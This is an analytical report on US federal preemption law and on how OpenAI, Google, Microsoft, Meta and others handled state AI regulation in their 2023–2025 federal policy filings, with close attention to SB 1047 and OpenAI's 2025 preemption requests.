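# Federal preemption requests in AI companies' 2025 policy filings

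## How federal law overrides state law, and how companies ask for it

Federal preemption in the United States is when federal law overrides state law. In March 2025, several leading AI companies asked the White House for federal preemption of the AI laws that states had passed or were considering. Congress then debated a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws, the president signed an executive order about them in December 2025, and members of Congress wrote further bills in 2026.

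The same companies had also written to the government in 2023, so it matters whether the request was new in 2025. It matters more which legal duties each proposal would leave in place. State rules are one source of these duties for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and Congress could remove those rules without replacing them with any federal safety duty. Understanding the dispute requires a little constitutional law and some care about what a company's letter to the government can prove.

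### Express, field and conflict preemption

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the US Constitution, makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow it even when state law conflicts with it. *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), divides the resulting doctrine into express and implied preemption, and divides implied preemption into field and conflict preemption.

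Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 forbids states to enforce laws "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline, and in 1992 the Supreme Court relied on those words to stop states from policing how airlines advertised fares. How much state law a statute displaces depends heavily on its wording. Courts read "related to" broadly. A railroad statute displaces state rules only where a federal regulation is already "covering" the subject, and the Court read that word more narrowly. It barred lawsuits over a train's speed, which federal rules limited, but allowed them over poor warning devices at a crossing.

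As the railroad case suggests, a lawsuit can count as state law too. In June 2026 the Court decided *Monsanto v. Durnell* by seven votes to two. As Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, federal pesticide law now bars state-law claims that a label lacked a cancer warning if the Environmental Protection Agency approved the label without one. Whether a federal law blocks such suits depends on its wording. Adkins and colleagues report that a ban on state "requirements" normally covers the duties that judges enforce through damages suits, but that the Court read a ban on any state "law or regulation" about boat safety as allowing those suits. The choice between these phrases in an AI bill may therefore determine whether injured people can sue.

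Field preemption does not require an express preemption clause. Courts infer it when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly, or the federal interest in it is so dominant, that states have no room to regulate it. Nuclear safety is a standard example. A state may not write its own radiation safety rules for power plants, even rules that would reinforce the federal ones. But some state law still applies to nuclear facilities. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new plants until a state agency was satisfied about the disposal of spent fuel, because the state's reasons were economic. A year later it upheld punitive damages against a nuclear laboratory over an employee's contamination with plutonium.

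Under conflict preemption, federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. In the Court's own example, if federal law banned the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state banned those with less than 8%, no seller could obey both, so federal law would override the state's. A looser version of the test also overrides state laws that pose an "obstacle" to what Congress was trying to achieve. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have called for the Court to abandon that version.

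Implied preemption is of little use to an AI company while Congress has no broad AI statute, because no federal scheme occupies the field and state laws have little federal law to conflict with. For this reason, Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, doubted that existing federal regulations could preempt many of the state AI laws the White House was targeting. Courts also presume, though inconsistently, that federal law leaves the states' traditional powers over health and safety intact unless Congress clearly intends otherwise. A company that wants state AI laws preempted therefore has good reason to ask for an express preemption clause.

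### Floors and ceilings

Under a federal floor, states may demand more than federal law does. The federal hazardous waste statute, for example, lets states impose "more stringent" requirements. A federal ceiling bars states from demanding more. The Federal Meat Inspection Act rules out state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, and in 2012 the Supreme Court set aside California slaughterhouse rules on that ground, even though slaughterhouses could have complied with both sets of rules.

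States can keep a role even when federal law bars them from setting stricter rules. The Court has read two statutes with similar wording to permit state rules that duplicate the federal ones, and damages suits against companies that break those rules. When Congress wrote national rules for nutrition labels, it let states enforce the rules but not change them, as Fu and Phillips-Robins recount in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (2025). Congress overrode state car emissions rules in 1967 but allowed California, which had regulated first, to seek a waiver, and carmakers adapted to two standards.

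A rule's text does not always make clear whether it is a floor or a ceiling. Federal safety regulations once let carmakers choose among several restraint systems, and people later sued Honda under state law for building a car without a driver's airbag. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected the claims because regulators had wanted a "variety and mix" of systems on the road, which made the rule a ceiling as well as a floor. In a later case about seatbelts, the Court allowed the claim because it concluded that giving carmakers a choice was not an important aim of that rule.

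How much protection survives under a federal ceiling depends on how high Congress sets it. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress typically replaces the state law it removes, but the replacement can offer much less protection. After Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, Congress barred such state laws and substituted a far weaker federal standard. When Congress preempted state regulation of airlines, it also cut federal regulation. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* and a companion essay on federalism show that even the airline law was narrow. It let states keep their rules on damaged luggage, airport zoning and much else, whereas the 2025 moratorium would have removed nearly all state law aimed at AI and replaced it "with nothing".

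It is debatable whether the Constitution permits such a bare form of preemption. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting, the Supreme Court held that Congress can preempt state law only when it regulates private actors, and may not give orders to state legislatures (Congressional Research Service, *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering*). Fu and Phillips-Robins take this to mean that Congress must create its own federal scheme before it can stop states from regulating a field. The account in Adkins and colleagues suggests a less demanding requirement. They read the airline clause as valid because it gives airlines a federal right to do business free of certain state rules. If conferring a right is enough, Congress could perhaps give AI developers one without imposing any duties on them.

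### Who has the power to preempt

Congress can preempt state law, but a federal agency can do so only when acting under a statute. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had tried to make states use its method of depreciating telephone equipment when they set local rates. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the FCC because Congress had withheld that power and "an agency may not confer power upon itself", however useful it thinks the policy would be.

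The dispute over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, is closer to the AI debate because the FCC wanted fewer rules. In 2018 it repealed its own net neutrality requirements, moved broadband into a legal category over which it has little authority, and forbade states to impose similar requirements. A federal appeals court threw out the blanket ban on state rules, reasoning that the FCC had given up its power to preempt when it gave up its power to regulate broadband. *Stepping In* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) traces this sequence through the later cases. An agency therefore needs authority from Congress to keep an industry free of both federal and state rules.

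Presidents are in an even weaker position, because an executive order can announce policy and direct federal officials but, as Bullock notes, generally cannot preempt state law. The White House therefore cannot grant a company's request for preemption on its own, but it can press Congress for a bill or direct agencies to look for authority in existing statutes.

### What a filing can prove

The companies made their requests in filings, which are written responses to a request for information (RFI). In an RFI, a federal agency invites the public to comment before the government settles a policy. Responding is voluntary and open to anyone, including companies, trade associations, universities, state governments, and private citizens. The agency does not have to follow the advice it receives.

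The National Science Foundation published its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* on 6 February 2025 on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), with answers due by 15 March. President Trump had ordered an AI Action Plan two weeks earlier, and officials asked which policies it should include. The stated aim was to sustain American "dominance" in AI and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" off the private sector. The list of some twenty suggested topics included chips, energy, export controls, and "regulation and governance", but did not mention state law. Each respondent could submit one answer of at most fifteen pages and had to declare that it was fit for publication and contained no confidential business information.

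Some companies released their filings at once. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, later published the collection as *Comments Received in Response to* the notice, which holds 10,068 responses after duplicates and irrelevant submissions were removed. Before that release, the law firm Mintz's *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* identified preemption as a theme of the technology companies' answers and noted that an organisation of state legislators had defended the states' work in the same consultation.

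The autumn consultation was narrower. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published on 26 September with answers due on 27 October, contained six questions about federal statutes, regulations and policies that hold AI back, and none about state law. The office requested citations to the exact rule and suggestions for waivers, clearer guidance or new legislation. It attributed most of the trouble to rules that assume a human is in charge, such as medical device rules written for products that do not keep updating. It also wrote that the benefits of AI could not come through "complete de-regulation".

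Officials had not asked about state law in either consultation, so a company that brought it up did so by choice, and in March it used part of its fifteen-page limit to do so. We can infer less from a filing that doesn't mention state law, especially in October, when a company may have left it out because it was answering the question put to it.

Filings are useful evidence because they carry a date and the company's name. Companies answering the same notice also write for the same reader at the same time, which makes their filings easier to compare than speeches or interviews. But a company could be expected to emphasize whatever it thought the administration would welcome, and by February 2025 the administration had already described its predecessor's AI order as a burden on innovation.

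Companies also lobby through private meetings, congressional testimony and their trade associations. BSA, the software industry's association, publicly argued for federal action in *Preemption With Precision* (2026), which was addressed to Congress and was not part of any consultation. Food manufacturers also took their case for preemption to Congress in the late 1980s, once many states were considering labelling bills. A filing shows what a company was willing to put on the record, but a company that didn't request preemption in its filing may still have asked for it elsewhere or left an association to ask.

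### A scale for the requests

"Asked for preemption" can mean anything from a complaint about paperwork to a demand that states stop regulating AI altogether. A five-level scale distinguishes these positions. The example sentences are invented.

| Level | What the filing contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No mention of state law | "The government should speed up permits for data centers." |
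| 1 | A complaint about fragmentation | "Fifty sets of AI rules make it hard for a small firm to sell nationwide." |
| 2 | A request for harmonisation | "Federal and state officials should agree on common definitions and one reporting form." |
| 3 | A request for preemption with a federal safety standard | "Congress should make frontier developers test their models and report serious incidents, and that law should replace state rules on the same risks." |
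| 4 | A request for preemption with voluntary duties or none | "Congress should override state AI laws, and developers should be free to share test results with the government." |

The word "patchwork", the companies' term for differing state rules on the same product, usually appears at level 1, where a company complains about the differences but doesn't ask anyone to remove them. At level 2, the company wants action, but states could take it themselves by copying one another's laws, or Congress could set minimum rules and let states add to them. A company that asks for strict federal duties but would leave stricter state laws in place therefore gets no higher than 2.

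The distinction between levels 3 and 4 is the most important one for frontier oversight, meaning the legal duties and government powers that apply to developers because of severe risks from their models. It depends on whether the federal duties would be binding. An offer to cooperate with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body known until 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, stays at level 4 if the company could withdraw at any time. A call for a "national framework" that would displace state law also stays at level 4 if the company names no duty that the framework would contain. This may be harsh on a company that had binding rules in mind but did not spell them out, though it should have done so in its filing.

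The levels do not measure how much state law a company wants to displace. Of two companies at level 4, one might want to displace only state rules on training frontier models, and the other every state law that mentions AI. Many proposals spare "generally applicable" laws, such as fraud law, which cover AI only because they cover everyone. LawAI finds that experts agree very little on which laws fit that category. For example, Tennessee's 2024 ban on copying a musician's voice applies to any technology, but legislators plainly passed it because of AI, and courts could rule either way on whether it would survive.

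## What the companies said about state law in 2023 and 2024

In four filings to the US Commerce Department between June 2023 and March 2024, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft gave detailed advice on AI and never mentioned state law. Meta came closer in March 2024, when it called for federal legislation to avoid fragmented rules. The claim that preemption requests were nearly absent before 2025 therefore holds up fairly well, although the evidence is thinner for 2023 than for 2024, and the country's largest business lobby was already asking Congress to override state privacy laws.

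All of these filings went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. In April 2023, NTIA opened a consultation on AI accountability. It asked for views on "self-regulatory, regulatory, and other measures" that would give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are legal, safe and trustworthy (NTIA, 2023). It received roughly 1,447 comments. In February 2024, NTIA opened a second consultation, on models with openly available weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can run or alter the model. NTIA counted 332 comments in the second consultation.

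Companies had an obvious place to ask for preemption in the 2023 consultation. In Question 34, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) reproduced in its reply, officials asked whether accountability requirements should be uniform "across the United States" and how best to achieve that. A company's silence about state law is therefore more significant in 2023 than in October 2025, when officials asked only about federal rules.

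### Licensing and audits in 2023

In its June 2023 *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy*, OpenAI supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. Under such a system, developers might have to register training runs that they expected to produce such a model, and might need a licence to build one that was likely to exceed anything already shown to be safe. Licence holders could then have to assess risks before deployment and adopt strong security. OpenAI also suggested licensing the companies that supply computing power, to enforce the other requirements.

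These duties would have been binding and stricter than most of what Congress has considered since, but OpenAI did not say what should happen to state law. Its description of the legal landscape listed bills in Congress, the European Union's AI Act and initiatives "around the world", but did not mention the states. It did use the word "harmonize", but about the voluntary risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US–EU trade council and other global efforts. The filing belongs at level 0 on the five-level scale.

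The federal licence that OpenAI proposed for AI models could have left the states with a large role or almost none, depending on a clause about state law that OpenAI did not discuss. A company that asks for federal licensing may not need to ask for preemption, because a thorough enough federal scheme can displace state rules by implication, as happened with nuclear safety. But OpenAI compared its proposal to licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, and the states' role varies widely across these fields. States charter their own banks, for example, and federal approval of a drug does not block every state lawsuit over its warnings.

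Microsoft (2023) also backed licensing that year, promising in a list of voluntary commitments to "support the development of a licensing regime" for highly capable models. Two months later its president, Smith (2023), told a Senate committee that federal law should require highly capable models used in critical infrastructure to have "safety brakes", or controls that let people stop a system. Smith also wanted to require developers to know who their customers were.

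Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concentrated on testing. In its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), it offered to help develop evaluations, best practices and an auditing framework that government agencies could use. Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability* describes NTIA as a possible coordinator that would set standards with NIST and other agencies. According to Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, Google proposed a "hub-and-spoke" model in which each sector's existing regulator would oversee AI with guidance from a central agency such as NIST.

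A survey from around that time supports the impression that preemption was not on the companies' public agenda. *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, by Wei, Moulange and colleagues, lists 27 proposals and marks which of them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had supported. All three supported independent evaluation before release. OpenAI and Anthropic favoured some form of licensing or registration, and Anthropic wanted evaluations to become mandatory eventually. None of the proposals concerns state law. The closest is a proposal to keep safety standards consistent between jurisdictions, which all three supported, but it is listed under international governance. The survey took nine person-hours, and it notes that a longer search might turn up more, so the absence of state law from the list is only weak evidence that nobody had raised the subject.

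The companies opposed some proposed rules in Europe, according to press reports and documents summarised by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns for stricter AI rules. In 2023, the institute reports, OpenAI pressed EU officials to weaken parts of the AI Act, arguing that a foundation model such as GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted it for a specific use. Google and Meta also lobbied against strict duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI's positions in Washington and Europe are compatible, since the licences it proposed in Washington were for future models and the European duties would have applied to a product it was already selling. But they suggest that the company was more comfortable with regulation that was still some way off.

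### Open weights in 2024

By March 2024 OpenAI was using softer language. In its reply on open weights, OpenAI (2024) wrote that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more should assess whether those models could cause a catastrophe, and should reduce any high risk before release. It did not mention licences or ask the government to require these steps. Instead it strongly supported the AI Safety Institute's "voluntary innovation-friendly and science-first approach". Some of the difference may come from the question, since NTIA was now asking about the release of weights rather than accountability in general, but OpenAI could still have repeated its earlier proposal.

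Microsoft (2024) mostly recommended voluntary frameworks and asked the government to use its purchasing power to reward safe products. It also wrote that certain dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make chemical or nuclear weapons, could trigger obligations including a licence for the model or for the environment running it. A federal agency with the relevant expertise would define those capabilities. Microsoft complained of "duplicative compliance efforts" between countries, whereas the later complaint about a patchwork concerned state laws. It proposed international standards, backed by agreements between governments, to reduce the duplication.

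In its *Response to Request for Comment* (2024), Google said it expected some future models to be too dangerous for open release. It proposed that policymakers and developers agree on capability thresholds that would trigger further testing or tighter security. Google used the word "harmonized" only when discussing software security.

One of Google's requests had implications for state law, although the company didn't present it that way. Google asked NTIA to explore policies that would place liability with whoever is closest to a product's end use, arguing that the original developer of an open model cannot see what others do with it. Liability is mostly a matter of state law, so a federal statute that adopted Google's preference could override state rules that hold developers responsible. The filing stays at level 0 because Google did not say which government should act.

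Unlike the other companies, Meta asked NTIA to point to the need for bipartisan federal legislation, informed by common technical standards, "in order to avoid a fragmented regulatory environment across the U.S." (Meta, 2024, executive summary). It wanted standards for risk assessments and evaluations to come from NTIA, NIST and companies' voluntary commitments to the White House. It also opposed restrictions on releasing open models.

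This is a request for harmonisation, which is level 2 on the scale. Meta did not say in the summary that the federal law should displace state law, and a federal floor could also have reduced fragmentation, though it is debatable whether a floor would have satisfied Meta. If Meta had a federal ceiling in mind, its position was already close to the one it took a year later.

The table rates what each company said. "Unchecked" marks known or possible filings that the ratings don't cover. These include any replies to OSTP's 2023 request for information on national AI priorities and to NIST's request for information under President Biden's October 2023 order on AI.

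| Company | Document | Date | Closest words to a request about state law | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reply to NTIA on accountability | 12 June 2023 | "harmonize the emergent accountability expectations for AI" (about national and global frameworks) | 0 |
| Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Anthropic | Any reply to NTIA on accountability | 2023 | – | Unchecked |
| OpenAI | Reply to NTIA on open weights | 27 March 2024 | None | 0 |
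| Google | Reply to NTIA on open weights | 27 March 2024 | "harmonized evaluations" (about software security) | 0 |
| Microsoft | Reply to NTIA on open weights | 27 March 2024 | "regulatory consistency through bilateral and multilateral agreements" (about other countries) | 0 |
| Meta | Reply to NTIA on open weights, executive summary | March 2024 | "avoid a fragmented regulatory environment across the U.S." | 2 |
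| Amazon, Anthropic | Any reply to NTIA on open weights | 2024 | – | Unchecked |
| All six | Any reply to OSTP or NIST | 2023–24 | – | Unchecked |

Only one rated filing dates from 2023, so the claim that the companies did not ask for preemption that year is based largely on OpenAI's comment and the survey by Wei and colleagues. A single request in an unchecked filing would weaken that claim, but it would take several to show that such requests were not "nearly absent".

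### What business associations were asking for

In June 2023, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of every kind, responded to NTIA's question about whether the lack of a federal privacy law was a problem. It said that a "50-state patchwork" burdened businesses and consumers, and that a national law would help only if it preempted state laws and set one standard.

That is a plain request for preemption, two years before the moratorium, but it concerned privacy rather than AI. The Chamber wanted Congress to settle privacy before legislating on AI at all. Asked directly about uniform AI requirements, it favoured industry-led standards and "harmonization with other regulatory frameworks", and it described the costs to companies operating in several countries. Its position on AI was therefore level 2 at most. Elsewhere in the letter, it used "patchwork" to mean the mass of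 guidelines that uncoordinated federal agencies might produce.

The Chamber seemed to accept that states would regulate some uses of AI. It advised "federal and/or state governments" considering laws on algorithmic bias to give a legal defence to companies that had tested their own systems and begun to fix the problems. It also cited the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which protects state insurance regulation from preemption by other federal law, as a reason not to impose a new federal standard on insurers.

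Privacy law and AI law still overlap. Some state privacy laws, including Colorado's, let people opt out of automated profiling in important decisions. A broad privacy statute of the kind the Chamber wanted could have displaced those provisions, and with them some state law on AI, but hardly any that dealt with severe risks from frontier models.

The Business Roundtable (2023), an association of more than 200 chief executives, also replied to NTIA. Its published principles called for rules tailored to each use of AI and urged officials to look for gaps in existing law before writing new rules, but did not include preemption. The two associations' positions suggest that the argument for one national rule was familiar to American business in 2023, and that the Chamber at least already had a version of it from the privacy debate, though neither association had yet used it against state AI laws.

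### Is there a published count?

The contrast drawn here between 2023 and 2025 rests on a handful of individual filings. A count of preemption requests by year would be better evidence. The closest thing to one is Dinesh's study in *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, which uses lobbying data and 36 public comments from AI companies to federal agencies to assess how far the companies shaped the AI Action Plan. Dinesh found several requests for preemption among the 2025 comments. The collection also includes earlier comments, but Dinesh did not publish a comparison between the years.

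The lobbying data are also inconclusive. By Dinesh's count, eight large AI companies disclosed lobbying Congress on AI-related bills a combined 84 times in 2024, including 30 by Microsoft and 22 by Google. These counts don't show what the companies wanted from the bills or whether any company privately asked for preemption.

### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, in February 2024, a month before the companies wrote to NTIA. Over the following months, it became the first serious attempt by an American state to regulate frontier developers because of catastrophic risk, and it drew the companies into a public argument about which level of government should do so.

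In its final form, the bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and assess before release whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. From 2026 they would have needed a yearly outside audit. They would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general, who could have sued them.

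Much of SB 1047 resembled the licence conditions that OpenAI had suggested to NTIA a year earlier, though the bill would not have required a licence. Its cost threshold was also close to the one in OpenAI's March 2024 comment.

OpenAI nevertheless opposed the bill. In an August 2024 letter to Wiener, it argued that the safety of frontier models was a matter for the federal government, largely because of their implications for national security. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, OpenAI also objected that outside evaluations and incident reports would hinder innovation, and warned that the bill could drive advanced research abroad.

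If OpenAI objected only to California imposing the duties, it should have accepted the same duties in a federal statute, and its 2023 comment suggests that it once would have. But by 2024 OpenAI was praising the AI Safety Institute's voluntary approach, so the burden of the duties was probably part of its objection, and a federal statute with the same duties would not have reduced that burden.

OpenAI's letter asked a state legislator to hold back and leave the matter to the federal government. California could have satisfied that request by dropping the bill, without any action from Congress, so the letter was not a request for preemption. But its position was close to asking the federal government to block state laws, which OpenAI did in March 2025, citing SB 1047 as an example of the laws it wanted preempted.

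Google registered its position as "oppose unless amended". According to the Future of Life Institute, it warned that state oversight could fragment regulation and asked California to align itself with federal efforts. Meta registered "concerns" and wanted a more flexible approach in line with federal policy. The Institute also lists licensing among the requirements Meta objected to, although the bill did not require a licence. Both companies objected to the bill's requirements as well as to the prospect of differing rules, so it is unclear from their letters whether they would have accepted a strict federal law.

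Anthropic instead offered to support the bill only if legislators amended it, and they softened several provisions in response to criticism from the company and others. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, called on California to pass the bill. The developers were divided over state regulation well before Congress took up the moratorium.

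The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, while smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. Google and Microsoft had made similar points to NTIA in March. Google warned against restricting models based on computing power "rather than capabilities", and Microsoft noted that small models were beginning to outperform much larger ones.

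But Newsom wrote that a California-only approach to frontier safety might well be warranted, especially if Congress failed to act, and he committed to working with the legislature on the issue in its next session.

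## OpenAI's filings of March and October 2025

On 13 March 2025, less than six months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI asked the White House to help protect AI companies from similar state laws. It made the request in its reply to the consultation on the AI Action Plan. OpenAI made a similar request on 27 October, in its reply to the consultation on regulatory reform, but gave it much less space. Both filings belong at level 4 on the five-level scale because OpenAI wanted Congress to override state rules on frontier models and offered only voluntary cooperation in their place. Chris Lehane, who runs the company's policy work, signed both.

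### The Economic Blueprint

OpenAI had published the idea two months before the March filing, a week before President Trump took office. Its *AI in America* (2025), better known as the Economic Blueprint, suggested a "defined, voluntary pathway" for developers of large language models to work with federal security agencies to design evaluations, test models and exchange information. In return, federal law would shield the developers from state rules about any risk that those agencies would "handle".

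That wording sensibly limited preemption to state rules on risks that a federal agency was also addressing, so state laws on deepfakes or hiring would have survived. But an agency might "handle" a risk merely by testing the models developers chose to submit, which is much less than a state could require.

The White House consultation did not open until February, so OpenAI cannot have thought of preemption just to answer it. The Blueprint did follow the election, though. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation described it as a pivot by a company that had stressed government oversight two years earlier, and the group's *Star Spangled AI* said OpenAI now rejected the need for oversight. That slightly overstates the change, because OpenAI still wanted federal experts with access to classified intelligence to work on testing its models, although it no longer proposed that anyone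 should be able to require this.

OpenAI defended preemption by citing the history of the car industry. Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of each car with a flag, and British carmaking suffered. In the United States, by OpenAI's account, the federal government helped the industry grow, partly by "preempting a state-by-state tangle of roads and rules". But this history also supports binding federal rules. Carmakers had to meet federal safety standards, and California could still seek a waiver for its own emissions rules.

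### The exchange proposed in March

OpenAI updated the Blueprint in February to add proposals on workforce training. It presented its March filing as building on the Blueprint (OpenAI, 2025). The filing makes five numbered proposals (Lehane, 2025). The first, titled "Preemption: Ensuring the Freedom to Innovate", comes before those on export controls, copyright, infrastructure and government use of AI, but fills only about one of the filing's fifteen pages.

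The proposal is a trade between companies and the federal government:

1. The Commerce Department would give AI companies a single "front door" to the federal government, perhaps by "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute. It would coordinate with the president's "AI Czar".
2. Companies of any size could work with officials on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Officials would learn about the models' risks and capabilities, set up testing facilities on secure federal premises, and coordinate technical standards for evaluating and safeguarding frontier models.
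3. The government would give companies classified threat intelligence and tools for reducing risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and Chinese espionage. It would also ease their path to federal contracts and protect any information they shared.
4. Participating companies would receive "liability protections including preemption" of state regulations that focus on frontier model security. Lehane gave SB 1047 as the example.

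In an interview that Insurance Journal carried, Lehane said part of the incentive for letting the institute review a model should be that a company could avoid "the state stuff", which he said would not be nearly as good as federal review.

It is unclear what a company would have to do to earn the protection. Lehane did not specify how many models it would have to submit, whether it would have to do so before release, or what would happen if the tests revealed a serious danger or the company later withdrew. By joining a programme with no stated obligations, a company could have escaped the safety protocol, audits and incident reports that a law like SB 1047 would require.

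The scope of the preemption is also unclear. Lehane began by offering companies relief from the 781 AI bills he said states had already introduced that year, which dealt with far more than frontier safety, but he ended by limiting preemption to rules on frontier model security. The narrower reading is more plausible, since he called the framework "tightly-scoped" and the limit appears where he listed what participants would get. But "liability protections" could include more than preemption, and Lehane complained in the next sentence about uncertainty from "some state-based liability regimes". OpenAI did not say whether Congress should address that complaint by blocking only state regulators or by also stopping injured people from suing.

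SB 1047 had already failed when OpenAI cited it, so the company must have been worried about similar bills. In the Verge article *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?*, Nguyen (2025) inferred from the citation that OpenAI wanted to avoid laws that make large developers liable for damages and protect whistleblowers. Nguyen also noted that SB 1047 would have applied to frontier developers that did business in California, which meant essentially every AI lab in the country.

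### The China argument and footnote 5

OpenAI's main argument for preemption was competition with China. Lehane listed several of China's advantages, including its power to marshal resources quickly and the "regulatory arbitrage" that American states were creating. By this he meant that states could enforce their AI laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so American developers would bear costs that their Chinese competitors escaped. The release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed that America's lead was already narrow, so in his view the country could not risk this disadvantage.

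Lehane's argument about enforcement is plausible, because California's attorney general can sue OpenAI far more easily than DeepSeek, and anyone can download DeepSeek's models without dealing with the company. But Lehane didn't estimate what compliance would cost or how much a law like SB 1047 would slow a developer. He also warned that state laws could reduce the quality of training data, which has little to do with safety duties, so some of his argument was about laws his proposal would not clearly have preempted.

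A bigger problem is that the argument applies equally to federal rules. The licences that OpenAI supported in 2023 would also have burdened American developers while leaving most Chinese ones alone. In *OpenAI #11*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz remarked that every industry would like to claim that any requirement helps its competitors. But he accepted that Chinese developers could escape some American restrictions, and that this might become critical if the United States regulated as heavily as Europe. Dean Ball, then at the libertarian Mercatus Center, told Nguyen that the frontier labs emphasised China because they had noticed that it was "a good way to get people to pay attention".

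In footnote 5, Lehane acknowledged that overriding existing or future state laws would take "an act of Congress". The administration therefore could not, by itself, grant the preemption that was meant to reward companies for taking part. It could have carried out much of the rest of the proposal alone, since the Commerce Department already had an institute that worked with developers voluntarily, and agencies could share intelligence or speed up contracts under existing law.

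OpenAI was therefore asking the administration to support legislation, though it did not suggest any statutory text. Congress would have had to decide, among other things, whether a voluntary programme is enough of a federal scheme to support preemption after *Murphy v. NCAA*. Mowshowitz complained that the request made no sense legally. The footnote is a partial answer, since it shows OpenAI knew the president could not override state law on his own. The National Law Review later cited this concession in discussing the December 2025 executive order.

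### A request to California in August

Between the two filings, OpenAI tried an approach that did not need Congress. California's legislature was considering SB 53, a bill on frontier safety. On 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) asked Governor Newsom to let developers satisfy state requirements by signing the European Union's Code of Practice or by entering into a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. The Code sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the EU's AI Act. Lehane did not mention SB 53 by name.

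This was a request for harmonisation, or level 2 on the scale, because California would have been changing its own policy and could have changed it back. For a company that chose the CAISI route, though, the result might have been much like preemption, because the company would have replaced its duties under state law with an agreement it might be free to leave. The European route was more demanding, since the AI Act's duties are binding, but Lehane asked California to count a company as compliant once it signed the code, without checking whether the company followed it.

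OpenAI would have qualified immediately, because it had just announced that it would sign the code and had committed to evaluations with CAISI. Lehane also told Newsom that the code's requirements resembled many of those California was considering. If so, OpenAI was willing to accept similar duties from Europe, and its objection to California's version was probably more about duplication than the duties themselves.

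In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) nevertheless repeated the China argument, warning that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones ignored them. That warning is much weaker if American companies already follow equivalent European rules. A state law that closely matched the code would add some paperwork but would not require them to build a new safety programme.

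Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, four weeks before OpenAI's next filing.

### Preemption becomes a clause in October

Lehane (2025) opened the October filing by writing that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51, and he proposed a national target of 100 gigawatts a year. The first three of the filing's four parts cover manufacturing, energy regulation and the workforce. Preemption appears in the fourth, on national security, within a proposal to encourage more companies to work with CAISI.

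In October, Lehane suggested "working with Congress" to shield companies that partnered with CAISI from some liability, for example by preempting state rules on the security and safety of frontier models. Much of the wording came from the March filing, including the complaint about state liability regimes, but "safety" was new. A duty to protect a model's weights from theft is clearly about security, while a duty to assess whether the model could cause a disaster is more naturally described as safety. The addition may have made little practical difference, since Lehane's example in March, SB 1047, contained both kinds of duty. He gave no example in October, although SB 53 had just become law.

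He was clearer about what states could still do. He called them "laboratories for democracy" that could try out policies on child and teen safety, AI education and workforce development. The Blueprint had used the same phrase, but there OpenAI wanted states to support experiments with AI itself, for example in schools and healthcare. In October OpenAI accepted that states would make rules about some of AI's harms, but the subjects it left to them did not include severe risks from frontier models.

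| | March 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the document | First of five numbered proposals, with "Preemption" in the heading | A clause in the last of four parts, in a proposal about CAISI |
| State laws covered | Regulations on frontier model security, such as SB 1047, though the opening also promises relief from 781 AI bills | Laws and regulations on frontier model security and safety, with no example |
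| What companies owe in return | Voluntary cooperation through a federal "front door", with no stated minimum | Voluntary partnership with CAISI, with no stated minimum |
| Role of Congress | Must pass a law, as footnote 5 acknowledges | Would work with the administration on the protections, as the main text proposes |
| Subjects left to the states | None named | Child and teen safety, AI education, workforce development |

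OpenAI raised state law in its October filing even though the consultation was about federal rules, so the lower placing of preemption does not show that the company had lost interest in it. Several of Lehane's other suggestions answered the consultation directly, such as clearer export rules for companies testing whether their models could help make chemical weapons.

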